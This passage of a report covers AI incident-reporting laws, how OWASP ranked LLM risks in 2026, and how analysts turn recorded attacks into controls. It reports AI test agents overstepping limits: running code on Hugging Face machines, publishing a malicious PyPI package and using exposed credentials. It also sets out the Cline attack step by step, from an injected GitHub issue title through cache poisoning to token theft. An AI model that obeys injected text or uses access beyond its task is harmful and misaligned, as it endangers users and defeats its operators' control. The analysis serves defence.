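The main AI reporting duties apply mostly to companies that develop the largest models or supply systems for sensitive uses. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

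| Law | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Certain model thefts or losses of control that cause death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | New York Department of Financial Services |
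| EU rules for powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code of practice | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority |

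SB 53's reporting duty omits many serious attacks. O'Melveny, a law firm, explains that stealing or altering a powerful model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to losing control of a model. Deception is reportable without an injury, but Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) says it must increase catastrophic risk.

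A thief could therefore copy the weights of a leading model without creating an immediate duty to report under SB 53. The Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant wouldn't create one either, unless they led to one of the listed harms. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Nobody is known to have been injured, so any duty would probably depend on whether the agents' evasion of controls counted as deception that increased catastrophic risk.

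Other defenders may learn little from a required report. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, says California officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The California Legislature's summary of the bill says the reports are exempt from public records requests. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. McGuireWoods (2025) says only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

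The EU's code for powerful models is more useful for security attacks because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, although the case is complicated by the fact that OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. The Next Web says the wiki episode didn't fit neatly into the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duty to report serious incidents is binding.

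Under the high-risk rules, the duty to report depends on the harm, whatever its cause. A provider might have to report an attack that made its recruitment system unlawfully reject women, but not one that a filter stopped. The EU has postponed its main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In practice this also delays much of the reporting, because the duty applies only to systems classified as high-risk.

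None of these rules would normally cover the furniture shop's stolen addresses, but ordinary data-protection law might. In the EU, a business generally has to tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering a breach that poses a risk to people. The shop could report what it lost without other shops learning how the email hijacked its agent.

### US plans for sharing

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Similar centres already help banks and other industries exchange warnings about attacks. An AI centre could do the same for threats to models and agents across critical infrastructure, but the plan doesn't specify what members would have to report or whether a small business could join.

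Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in summer 2026, is meant instead to coordinate repairs of flaws in ordinary software. Advanced AI models can find many of these flaws, and several companies may waste time investigating the same one. Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that government and industry engineers will use Gold Eagle to confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together. The furniture shop could benefit if Gold Eagle fixed a package its agent uses, but the clearinghouse isn't designed to collect reports of fraudulent emails that hijack agents.

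Legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information according to its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal data. Congress let the law expire in September 2025, revived it that November, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies would need to check that the protection is still in force before relying on it. Even if it is, the law was written for indicators of attacks and may not fit incidents in which an agent causes harm without a human attacker.

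More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop report says that conventional monitoring can miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to other services. Participants recommended common report formats, better preservation of evidence, and ways to withdraw a compromised agent's permissions quickly.

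NIST plans a community for people who handle AI incidents and may update its general guides to incident response and threat sharing. These plans are for guidance, so they won't create a duty to report. A Senate bill introduced in September would establish a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, someone would have to reintroduce it.

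Workshop participants also found that suppliers often control the evidence a victim needs. They recommended contracts that require suppliers to give notice of incidents, preserve records and allow audits. The furniture shop could ask now for a contract that requires its agent's supplier to warn the shop within two days if another customer's agent is hijacked, and to provide access to logs from the shop's own agent for at least 90 days.

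## What incident counts show, and how OWASP weighed them against expert votes

Public trackers miss many attacks on AI systems, and they miss a much larger share of some kinds than of others, so their totals don't reliably show which kinds are most common. OWASP faced this problem in 2026, when it first used incident counts to help rank the risks of language-model applications. Its voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incident data alone it wouldn't have made the top ten.

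### From attacks to records

A simple model multiplies five quantities for one kind of attack over one year:

recorded incidents = systems exposed × attempts per system × success rate × share detected × share disclosed

The last factor covers both the victim's decision to publish and the tracker's decision to include the case under its own rules. Here are invented figures for two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
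|---|---|---|
| Systems exposed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per system | 5 | 0.2 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 30% |
| **Successful attacks** | **50** | **60** |
| Share detected | 20% | 90% |
| Share disclosed | 10% | 50% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **1** | **27** |

Attack A could be an email with hidden instructions for shops' AI agents. Criminals send it to huge numbers of shops, but it nearly always fails, and the shops it works on rarely notice. Attack B could be a break-in that locks a company's AI servers until it pays a ransom. Few criminals try this, but it often works, and the victim is almost certain to notice.

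The records make attack B look 27 times as common as attack A, but it succeeded only 20% more often. Attack A's single record is also only an average. If each of its 50 successes has a 2% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that no tracker records any of them.

The furniture shop would rather know how likely each attack is to succeed against a business like itself, which it can't estimate without the number of exposed systems. If every success hits a different system, attack A succeeds against 0.5% of exposed systems in a year and attack B against 6%. A shop exposed to both is therefore 12 times as likely to be hit by attack B as by attack A. Comparing only the number of successes or records would give a different ratio.

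The number of attempts matters too. Criminals try attack A 50,000 times and attack B only 200 times, so attack A would be much worse if its victims' defences weakened. If its success rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, it would succeed 500 times but still produce only about ten records. Trackers can't supply either denominator, because nobody files a report about a system that no one attacked, and few people report failed attempts.

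### Why a rising total can mislead

If twice as many businesses use agents next year and nothing else changes, Attack A will succeed 100 times and produce two records on average. The total harm will double, which matters to a government or an insurer, but the furniture shop's risk will stay the same.

Records can also rise without more attacks. If victims of attack B start disclosing 80% of the cases they detect instead of 50%, records rise from 27 to about 43. Records can also fall while the attack gets worse. If attack B succeeds 120 times instead of 60, but the attackers have learned to copy data quietly instead of locking servers, victims might detect only 40% of the cases. With disclosure still at 50%, that gives 24 records, three fewer than the year before.

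A new European law could have an uneven effect of this kind. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, reports *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026). The law doesn't cover how a customer sets up an agent. If those warnings lead to more public records, exploitation of product flaws will appear to grow faster than exploitation of badly chosen permissions, even if attackers exploit both as often as before.

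The same difficulty came up with older attacks. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, responded to a news story reporting that SQL injection vulnerabilities had surged to their highest level in three years. The figures came from the National Vulnerability Database, which takes its entries from the CVE catalogue. CVE isn't guaranteed to cover every publicly disclosed flaw, so a surge in entries could mean more flaws or just better coverage.

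The model oversimplifies by treating the factors as separate. A theft of a million records is more likely to be noticed and reported than a theft of fifty, so public incident records over-represent large losses. The model is still useful because it shows why a count is hard to interpret on its own. Many different combinations of the five unknown quantities give the same total, so an analyst needs outside evidence about at least some of them.

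### How OWASP made its 2026 list

OWASP's earlier lists of risks for language-model applications relied on votes by practitioners. Hundreds of practitioners voted again for the edition released in early August 2026, but the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of these records, or 86%, as detailed enough to categorize. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the decisions.

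The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leaders' reason, which is that the list is a consensus product and "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn practitioners' judgement. This was the result:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Content that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend |
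| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or passwords |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or freedom than the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Untrustworthy models, data and software packages |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs or exhaust computing power |
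| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False or misleading output that people or software act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Leaks of instructions and tool descriptions that users aren't meant to see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable stores from which a model retrieves text |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it |

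The codes changed along with the order. LLM06 went from excessive agency in the 2025 list to unbounded consumption in the 2026 list. The two editions were especially easy to confuse in August because OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, as Eric (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*.

A risk's rank can change for several reasons, and because ranks are relative, a risk can fall even while it gets worse. According to Help Net Security, unbounded consumption rose four places because of practitioners' votes, misinformation rose two because of the incident data, and excessive agency rose because of both. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the category. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says it fell because the other risks had become more urgent, not because it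 had become safe.

The figure of 6,639 is probably well above the number of times somebody suffered harm, because many entries in vulnerability databases are flaws that no attacker is known to have used. Most descriptions of the data call the entries real incidents, which is probably too generous.

Combining two kinds of database creates another problem, because the number of records from each can determine which risk ranks higher. Suppose 40% of the records in a harm database concern misinformation and none concern improper output handling, while 20% of the records in a vulnerability database concern output handling and none concern misinformation. With 1,000 harm records and 5,000 vulnerability records, output handling leads by 1,000 to 400. With 3,000 of each, misinformation leads by 1,200 to 600. OWASP would need to give separate counts for each source to show how much this affected its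 ranking.

### Why a plain average doesn't give OWASP's order

Prompt injection would not rank first under the obvious way of combining the vote with the data, which is to average each risk's two ranks and give the vote three times the weight.

The comparison with sensitive information disclosure shows why. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security testing, says this was the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agreed. Since prompt injection won the vote, sensitive information disclosure presumably came second on both measures. If prompt injection came twelfth in the data, the weighted averages would be:

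- prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75
- sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2

A lower number is better, so sensitive information disclosure would rank first by a wide margin. Prompt injection would rank below it even if it had come eleventh in the data, the best possible place outside the top ten, because its average would be 3.5. With ranks of 1 and 12, prompt injection would stay first only if the data counted for less than one-eleventh (about 9%) of the total.

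The same method works much better for misinformation. If it came tenth in the vote and first in the data, its weighted average would be 7.75, which roughly fits its final rank of seventh.

Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs all report the 75/25 split, but none of them gives a formula. OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Suppose the leader on each measure scores 1. If sensitive information disclosure scored 0.6 in the vote and 0.9 in the data, while prompt injection scored 1 and 0.1, prompt injection would rank higher, with 0.775 against 0.675. Prompt injection would stay ahead as long as its lead in the vote was more than a third of its deficit in the data.

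OWASP may instead have limited how far the data could move an entry. ReversingLabs says the leaders explained that a quarter of the weight is enough to shift an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the data are far apart, but it doesn't say how many places make up a tier.

A third possibility is that the leaders kept prompt injection at the top by their own judgement. Invicti says it stayed first mainly because of the "defense effect", OWASP's argument that good defences keep recorded injections low. ReversingLabs says the balance between votes and data determined every final rank, which would rule out a separate decision by the leaders.

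If OWASP averaged the scores, prompt injection's first place reflects the size of its lead in the vote, whatever the reason for its low incident count. If the leaders made an exception, first place depends on defences having actually lowered that count. OWASP could show which happened by publishing each risk's vote score and data score.

Those scores would also resolve a disagreement about excessive agency. In an announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says excessive agency is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly. Invicti says much the same in one passage, but elsewhere says the two fully match only on sensitive information disclosure. Bargury may mean that both measures supported a higher place for excessive agency, not that they gave it the same rank. Zenity also benefits when customers worry about AI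 agents.

### The defence effect and its rivals

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count of prompt injection incidents: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This would make prompt injection like attack A in the model, with many attempts and few successes.

This is plausible, because models rarely followed the real web injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested. A defence can also limit the harm after an injection fools the model. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". If the furniture shop's agent could open only the fraudster's own record, the injection might still fool the model, but there would be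 no theft to report.

The same argument could attribute any low count to good defences, so injection would look dangerous however few incidents were recorded. To show that defences are keeping the count low, OWASP needs separate evidence that attackers try often and that defences stop them. Some of the available evidence points the other way. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. He and OWASP could both be right only if defences outside the model are stopping most attacks.

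Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet such leaks rank near the top of the incident data. A leak may be easier to notice than an injection, and the law often requires a company to report one. These differences in detection and disclosure could explain much of the gap.

Here are five invented explanations for the same result, ten recorded injections in a year across 10,000 exposed systems. The model needs an extra factor for this comparison, the share of published cases that a classifier labels as prompt injection:

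| Explanation | Attempts per system | Success rate | Detected | Disclosed | Labelled as injection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 100% | 100 |
| Poor detection | 10 | 5% | 1% | 20% | 100% | 5,000 |
| Missing CVE entries | 10 | 5% | 50% | 0.4% | 100% | 5,000 |
| Wrong labels | 10 | 0.5% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 500 |
| Few attempts | 0.2 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 100% | 100 |

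The number of successful attacks ranges from 100 to 5,000, even though the public record is identical. The best response also varies. Strong defences are worth keeping, poor detection requires better logs, and wrong labels only require rechecking the records.

#### Poor detection

A victim has to notice that something went wrong and then work out that an injection caused it, which can be hard. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes an example from the 2026 list in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket, feedback form or issue tracker. An employee's AI system reads the text and uses the employee's access to copy source code or empty a database. The log may show only the employee's account doing things it is allowed to do.

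Companies could test this explanation by taking a random sample of their agents' past sessions and searching the full inputs, outputs and tool calls for unnoticed injections. Many successful injections would count against the defence effect, while many attempts with hardly any successes would support it, provided that the reviewers could recognise a success. Companies could check this by planting a few known injections in the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

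#### Missing CVE entries

OWASP relied partly on vulnerability databases, which are a poor source of data on prompt injection because the weakness has no CVE identifier of its own.

Comparing OWASP's data with a separate list of injection cases would give a rough estimate of how many cases OWASP's data are missing. Suppose OWASP's data contain 200 cases, the other list contains 150, and 30 appear in both. OWASP has found 20% of the cases on the other list. If it has found the same share of all publicly known cases, there are about 1,000 in total (200 ÷ 0.2), and about 800 are missing from its data.

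This works only if the two lists come from independent sources. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, the open index on GitHub, would be a bad choice because it imports records from other public databases. Companies' bug bounty reports would be better. The companies could say how many injections they had confirmed and how many of those had become public, without revealing the details.

#### Wrong labels

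One attack can fit several of OWASP's categories. If the fraudster's email makes the shop's agent send out fifty addresses, the attack starts with prompt injection, succeeds because of excessive agency and ends in sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that can assign only one label might well assign disclosure, particularly if the report describes what leaked in more detail than how it leaked.

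OWASP's own document gives some reason to suspect this. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in it that arranges the ten risks in three rings:

- **Entry points:** prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning
- **Amplifiers:** excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling
- **Impacts:** sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation

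Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation, which did well in the incident data, are both impacts, while prompt injection, which ranked much lower there than in the vote, is an entry point. You would expect this pattern if the classifiers tended to file attacks under their results. That explanation would be more convincing if supply-chain attacks and poisoning, the other two entry points, had also ranked much lower in the data than in the vote.

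This explanation is the easiest to test because OWASP already has the records. People could read a random sample of 300 and give each record every label that fits. Suppose they found prompt injection in 30 of the 300, and the classifiers had found it in only six. The reviewers' rate would imply about 660 cases across all 6,639 records, compared with about 130 at the classifiers' rate. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 440 to 890, but even 440 would be more than three times the classifiers' figure.

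The reviewers should also look at the 1,075 records that the classifiers couldn't sort. If reports of injections tend to be vague about the cause, a disproportionate number of those reports may be in this group.

#### Few attempts

Attackers may rarely use prompt injection. The scans of public web pages found few clearly hostile instructions, which supports this explanation for the web but provides little evidence about emails and support tickets.

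Logs from companies that filter messages for AI agents would help explain a low incident count, because they include the attempts that failed. A company could send the attacks it had collected to copies of its agent with and without each defence. If 30% of real attack emails worked on the unprotected copy and 0.1% on the protected one, and such emails arrived every day, that would be strong evidence that the defence was keeping the count low. If hardly any arrived, the defence would explain little of the low count.

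Wrong labels and missing CVE entries seem the best explanations to check first, because OWASP's choice of categories and databases could produce a low count for prompt injection even if defences were weak and attacks were common. Defences probably contribute too, since many injections fail, but OWASP's figures don't show how much. Invicti's conclusion that low counts mean "the defenses are working" is therefore too confident. It also conflicts with Invicti's own warning that defences mostly don't cover instructions hidden in images, audio and video.

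### Why misinformation did better in the data than in the vote

The opposite happened with misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident data. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Invicti, is that a wrong answer now often leads to a wrong action because software acts on what a model writes. Invicti adds that voters may be judging the risk by how people used language models in the past.

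That may be part of it, but misinformation also has far more chances to occur than an attack does, because any ordinary answer can be wrong. If 10,000 agents each answer 10,000 questions a year, and one answer in 10,000 causes some harm, that makes 10,000 harmful errors a year with no attacker involved. People can also see many of these errors in the answers they receive, whereas a hijacked agent may leave no visible sign.

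The choice of sources probably matters here too. Misinformation rarely qualifies for a CVE identifier, so most of the misinformation cases must have come from the database of AI harms. Such databases include many cases of misinformation and toxic content, as Piao and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database.

So the high count doesn't show that agents acting on false information are the main problem. A chatbot that invents a news story would count, and a classifier might also include deliberate propaganda. Invicti's example of the newer danger is an AI assistant that reports a nonexistent security flaw, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. Hardly anyone would report that to a public database, so such mistakes could be common and still barely appear in the data.

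The voters weren't necessarily wrong either. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and work on, while the data reflect harm that has already happened. A practitioner can reasonably rank a rare theft of a whole customer database above a thousand wrong answers about delivery times, but an incident count gives those answers a thousand times the theft's weight.

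Headlines and earlier OWASP lists can influence how practitioners vote. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions, and some voters may have ranked it first again partly because it topped the earlier lists. OWASP could reduce this effect by asking voters to estimate separately how often each risk causes harm and how severe that harm is. Analysts could then compare only the frequency estimates with the incident data.

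For threat intelligence, the misinformation category also needs splitting. A fraudster might plant a false returns policy on a web page so that the furniture shop's agent approves refunds it should refuse, or the agent might invent the same policy unprompted. OWASP's definition of misinformation covers both cases, but only the planted policy is evidence of an attack.

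## From a recorded attack to a control

To decide what the furniture shop should change about its agent, an analyst needs a detailed account of an attack on a similar system, not just an accurate count of incidents. The analyst breaks the attack into techniques, works out which defence should have stopped it, and lists the controls that act on each technique. Comparing several attacks shows which techniques recur, and repeating an attack on a safe copy of the system shows whether a control works.

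### How an issue title could lead to a software release

Cline is an open-source AI tool for writing code. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, a public site for software packages. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the program also got the AI assistant OpenClaw without asking. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but automated systems also download packages, so fewer people may have been affected.

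The attacker changed nothing else in the program, and OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the harm was small. It was still a security incident, because a stranger had altered Cline's product and could have used the same access to distribute malware.

The AI Incident Database links to the two most useful accounts. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's version. *Clinejection* is by Adnan Khan, the researcher who had found the weakness and warned the company weeks earlier.

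In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file. Khan worked out how an attacker could use an issue to reach Cline's publishing tokens, the passwords that software uses to release new versions. The route used GitHub's cache, which stores files so that later automated jobs run faster.

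| Step | What the attacker does | Why nothing stops it | Control for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hides instructions in an issue's title | The title goes straight into Claude's prompt | Limit who can trigger the agent |
| 2 | Gets Claude to install a package containing the attacker's code | The agent can run any command | Allow only file reading and a few GitHub commands |
| 3 | Fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the real files, then adds poisoned ones | The agent's job and the nightly release job share a cache | Keep the cache out of jobs that hold publishing tokens |
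| 4 | Steals the tokens when the release job loads the poisoned files | Tokens for test versions can also publish the main product | Use separate packages and tokens for test versions |
| 5 | Publishes an altered version | The stolen npm token still works | Revoke the token and check that it no longer works |

Only the first two steps are specific to AI, and in ATLAS they would be prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools. The other three are ordinary techniques for attacking software developers. Cline had already restricted the agent's GitHub permissions so it could read the code but not change it. The shared cache gave the attacker a way around that restriction.

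Step 3 had also become easier shortly before Cline built the agent. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once every 24 hours. It then began deleting old files as soon as a cache exceeded 10 gigabytes, so an attacker could replace them within minutes. A security review of the cache from October 2025 would therefore have been out of date by the time Cline built the agent.

The evidence is better for some steps than for others. Rizwan confirms that somebody used a stolen token to publish the altered version. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in release jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, including a trace typical of Cacheract, an attack tool he had published. But he says it is unclear whether the intruder got in through the agent, although that was the most obvious route. The blog post that LWN quotes presents the injection as fact, but an analyst should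 record steps 1 and 2 as presumed.

### Finding the defence that failed

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but staff deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the stolen one was still active.

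On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX, a site that distributes extensions for code editors. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. The attacker published the altered program six days later.

So Cline removed the AI part of the weakness eight days before the attack reached its users. Buying a prompt injection filter in response would have made no difference. Cline needed to answer Khan in January, before the first suspicious failures, or to test the old token in February.

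Khan's route would also have exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extensions, which matter more because Cline had claimed 5 million installs. Cline did revoke those tokens properly, and its later audit found no unauthorised versions of the extensions. One case can't prove that revoking the tokens prevented an attack, since the attacker may never have intended to target the extensions. But that explanation fits the anonymous person's claim to have credentials for both sites.

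Another control, Cline's official release process, required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the npm token could bypass it by publishing directly. An analyst therefore has to check whether a control covers every route to the harm.

Rizwan lists changes that clearly came from the incident. Cline removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials, and said any future automation of this kind would have read-only access and no ability to run commands. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Instead, the release job on GitHub proves its identity each time it publishes, and each version carries a signed record of the source code it came from. These changes depend on one another, because an attacker who took control of the release job could still publish from inside it. Staff must also test a credential after revoking it, instead of trusting a management page.

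### Which steps keep coming back

One attack may have succeeded because of an unusual combination of mistakes. An analyst can compare it with other attacks to look for a control that would have interrupted several of them.

SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, a summary of OWASP's round-up for the third quarter of 2026, describes three cases. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, using exposed credentials and running code on 41 of the site's production machines. In another, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware spread through more than 170 software packages and led to the theft of some credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices.

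In the last case, a Claude agent in a test found setup instructions that named a nonexistent package. It published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials exposed there to get into a security company's systems.

| Attack | Prompt injection | Stolen or exposed credentials | Malicious package |
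|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Presumed | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Claude's PyPI package | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

All four attacks involved credentials, but at most one involved prompt injection. Credentials that expire quickly and give access only to what a task needs would probably have limited the damage in each case. OWASP likewise recommends narrow credentials, along with stronger network isolation, tighter control over who can publish software, and monitoring of agents.

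This is a small, hand-picked set of attacks, mostly on software developers. Two of them were carried out by test agents, with no criminal involved. Prompt injection may matter more for the furniture shop, since email is the easiest way for a stranger to reach its agent. But the lesson about credentials still applies to the agent's database account.

### Repeating the attack on a copy

Khan tested the start of the attack on a copy of Cline's code repository, using his own Anthropic account. He wrote an issue title that imitated an error message and told Claude to install a helper program before continuing. Claude ran the installation command in every attempt. The test didn't put Cline's users at risk. It showed that the entry point worked, but it didn't cover the whole route to the publishing tokens.

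The furniture shop could do much the same with a copy of its agent, a database of invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. To avoid a repeat of Anthropic's incidents, the tester should first check that the copy can't reach the internet or real mail.

The tester begins by running the attack without the new control. If the attack fails anyway, a failure with the control in place proves little. A filter that tries to recognise hostile emails may catch an email once and miss the same email later, so the tester needs to run many trials. If the attack fails in all n trials, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is about 5% for 60 trials and 1% for 300. This limit applies only to the wordings the tester tried.

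Testing a limit on the database account takes far fewer trials. The tester can assume the model has already been fooled, log in with the agent's credentials and ask for another customer's record.

Each control should get its own test like this, with the earlier ones switched off. Otherwise a good mail filter could hide a badly configured database for months. Cline could have checked that the stolen token was revoked by trying to log in with it, which would have taken seconds.

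### Ranking safeguards by the techniques they cover

Defenders can't repeat every known attack, so they also use broad maps of which controls address which techniques. The best-known precedent in ordinary security is the Community Defense Model from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit. CIS created it to show which of its recommended safeguards an organisation should adopt first.

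The current version seems to be 2.0, from September 2021. CIS used Verizon's annual report on data breaches to pick the five most common types of attack: web application hacking, misuse of privileges by insiders, malware, ransomware and targeted intrusions. For each type, analysts used industry data to list which techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK register attackers use. They then recorded which safeguards defend against each technique. A safeguard that acts on many techniques across several types of attack ranks highly.

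CIS (2021) reported that its 153 safeguards defend against about 86% of all the techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK. CIS (2020) had reported about 83% for the first version. CIS changed how it counted between the two versions, so the increase doesn't show that defences improved. Version 2.0 works at the level of sub-techniques and includes only those that a particular safeguard can prevent or detect.

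For ransomware, the basic safeguards cover 78% of the techniques attackers had used, and the full list, which adds the advanced safeguards, covers 92%, according to Government Technology's *CIS Releases New Data Road Maps to Guide Cyber Upgrades*. A small business can therefore get most of the coverage without adopting every safeguard.

The model offers limited help with attacks on AI. CIS's *Cyber-Attack Defense* says version 2.0 uses ATT&CK 8.2, which is years older than the AI techniques MITRE added in October 2026. The model would still have been relevant to much of the Cline attack, since three of the five steps did not involve a language model.

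### Do incidents change the AI frameworks?

Several frameworks now list controls for AI systems, and their publishers often describe these lists as responses to real threats. This may mean that an incident leads a company to review its own defences, or that it leads the publisher to change the list for everyone.

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is the most similar to the CIS model. It links threats from ATLAS to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies use. It covers each threat in four parts of a system: the environment (such as networks and storage), software, model and data. The same control may need a different check in each part. For example, restricting access to a model means controlling who can replace its weights, while restricting access to data means controlling who can add training examples. *SAFE-AI* also describes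 the risk that remains after an organisation applies the controls.

Incidents can affect SAFE-AI only through ATLAS, which includes demonstrations as well as real attacks. SAFE-AI maps techniques to controls, so it doesn't show which incident, if any, led to the choice of a control. The mapping dates from April 2025, so an agency that relies on it has to map the many techniques added to ATLAS since then.

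NIST is preparing its own control overlays for AI, each of which selects and adjusts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue for one kind of system. According to AI Era's *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*, NIST published an annotated outline for the project in early 2026. At that stage, there was no finished set of controls to revise in response to an incident.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). In its *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*, the Alliance tells companies to review their audit policies at least once a year, or after significant changes. A serious incident might well prompt such a review. But this schedule applies to companies that use the matrix, so readers can't infer from it how often the Alliance revises the matrix or whether incidents influence the revisions.

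HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security, requires a company to identify threats to its AI system before deploying a new model, at least every six months after that, and whenever the system has a security incident. The company must record each threat and the part of the system it concerns. If the fraudster's email worked, the furniture shop would have to review its list of threats straight away.

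HITRUST lists its sources for the requirement itself as standards, government guidance, frameworks from companies such as Google and Databricks, and a threat report from the security company HiddenLayer. It names no incident as a reason for it. That's reasonable, because a rule about reviewing threats would make sense even if nobody had yet attacked an AI system, but it doesn't show that incidents change HITRUST's controls.

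AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), changes most visibly. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the standard's tests include more than 5,000 attack scenarios based on real events and that AIUC updates them every quarter. New incidents could therefore change what testers try even when the written requirements stay the same.

Those requirements have changed too. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 for January 2026, and the July release that AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board has 51 in force. One addition requires companies to prevent leaks of passwords and other secrets, and the other concerns security flaws in code written by AI. A requirement that limited the data an agent collects now covers the data it can access.

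The rule on secrets fits the Cline attack well and appeared within months of it. But the requirement doesn't name an incident, and many companies were losing credentials in that period, so the Cline attack may not have prompted it. A note linking each change to the attacks behind it would let outsiders judge whether AIUC had learned the right lesson. Cline's own post-mortem links its changes to the attack much better than any of these frameworks' requirements do.

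### Coverage and effectiveness

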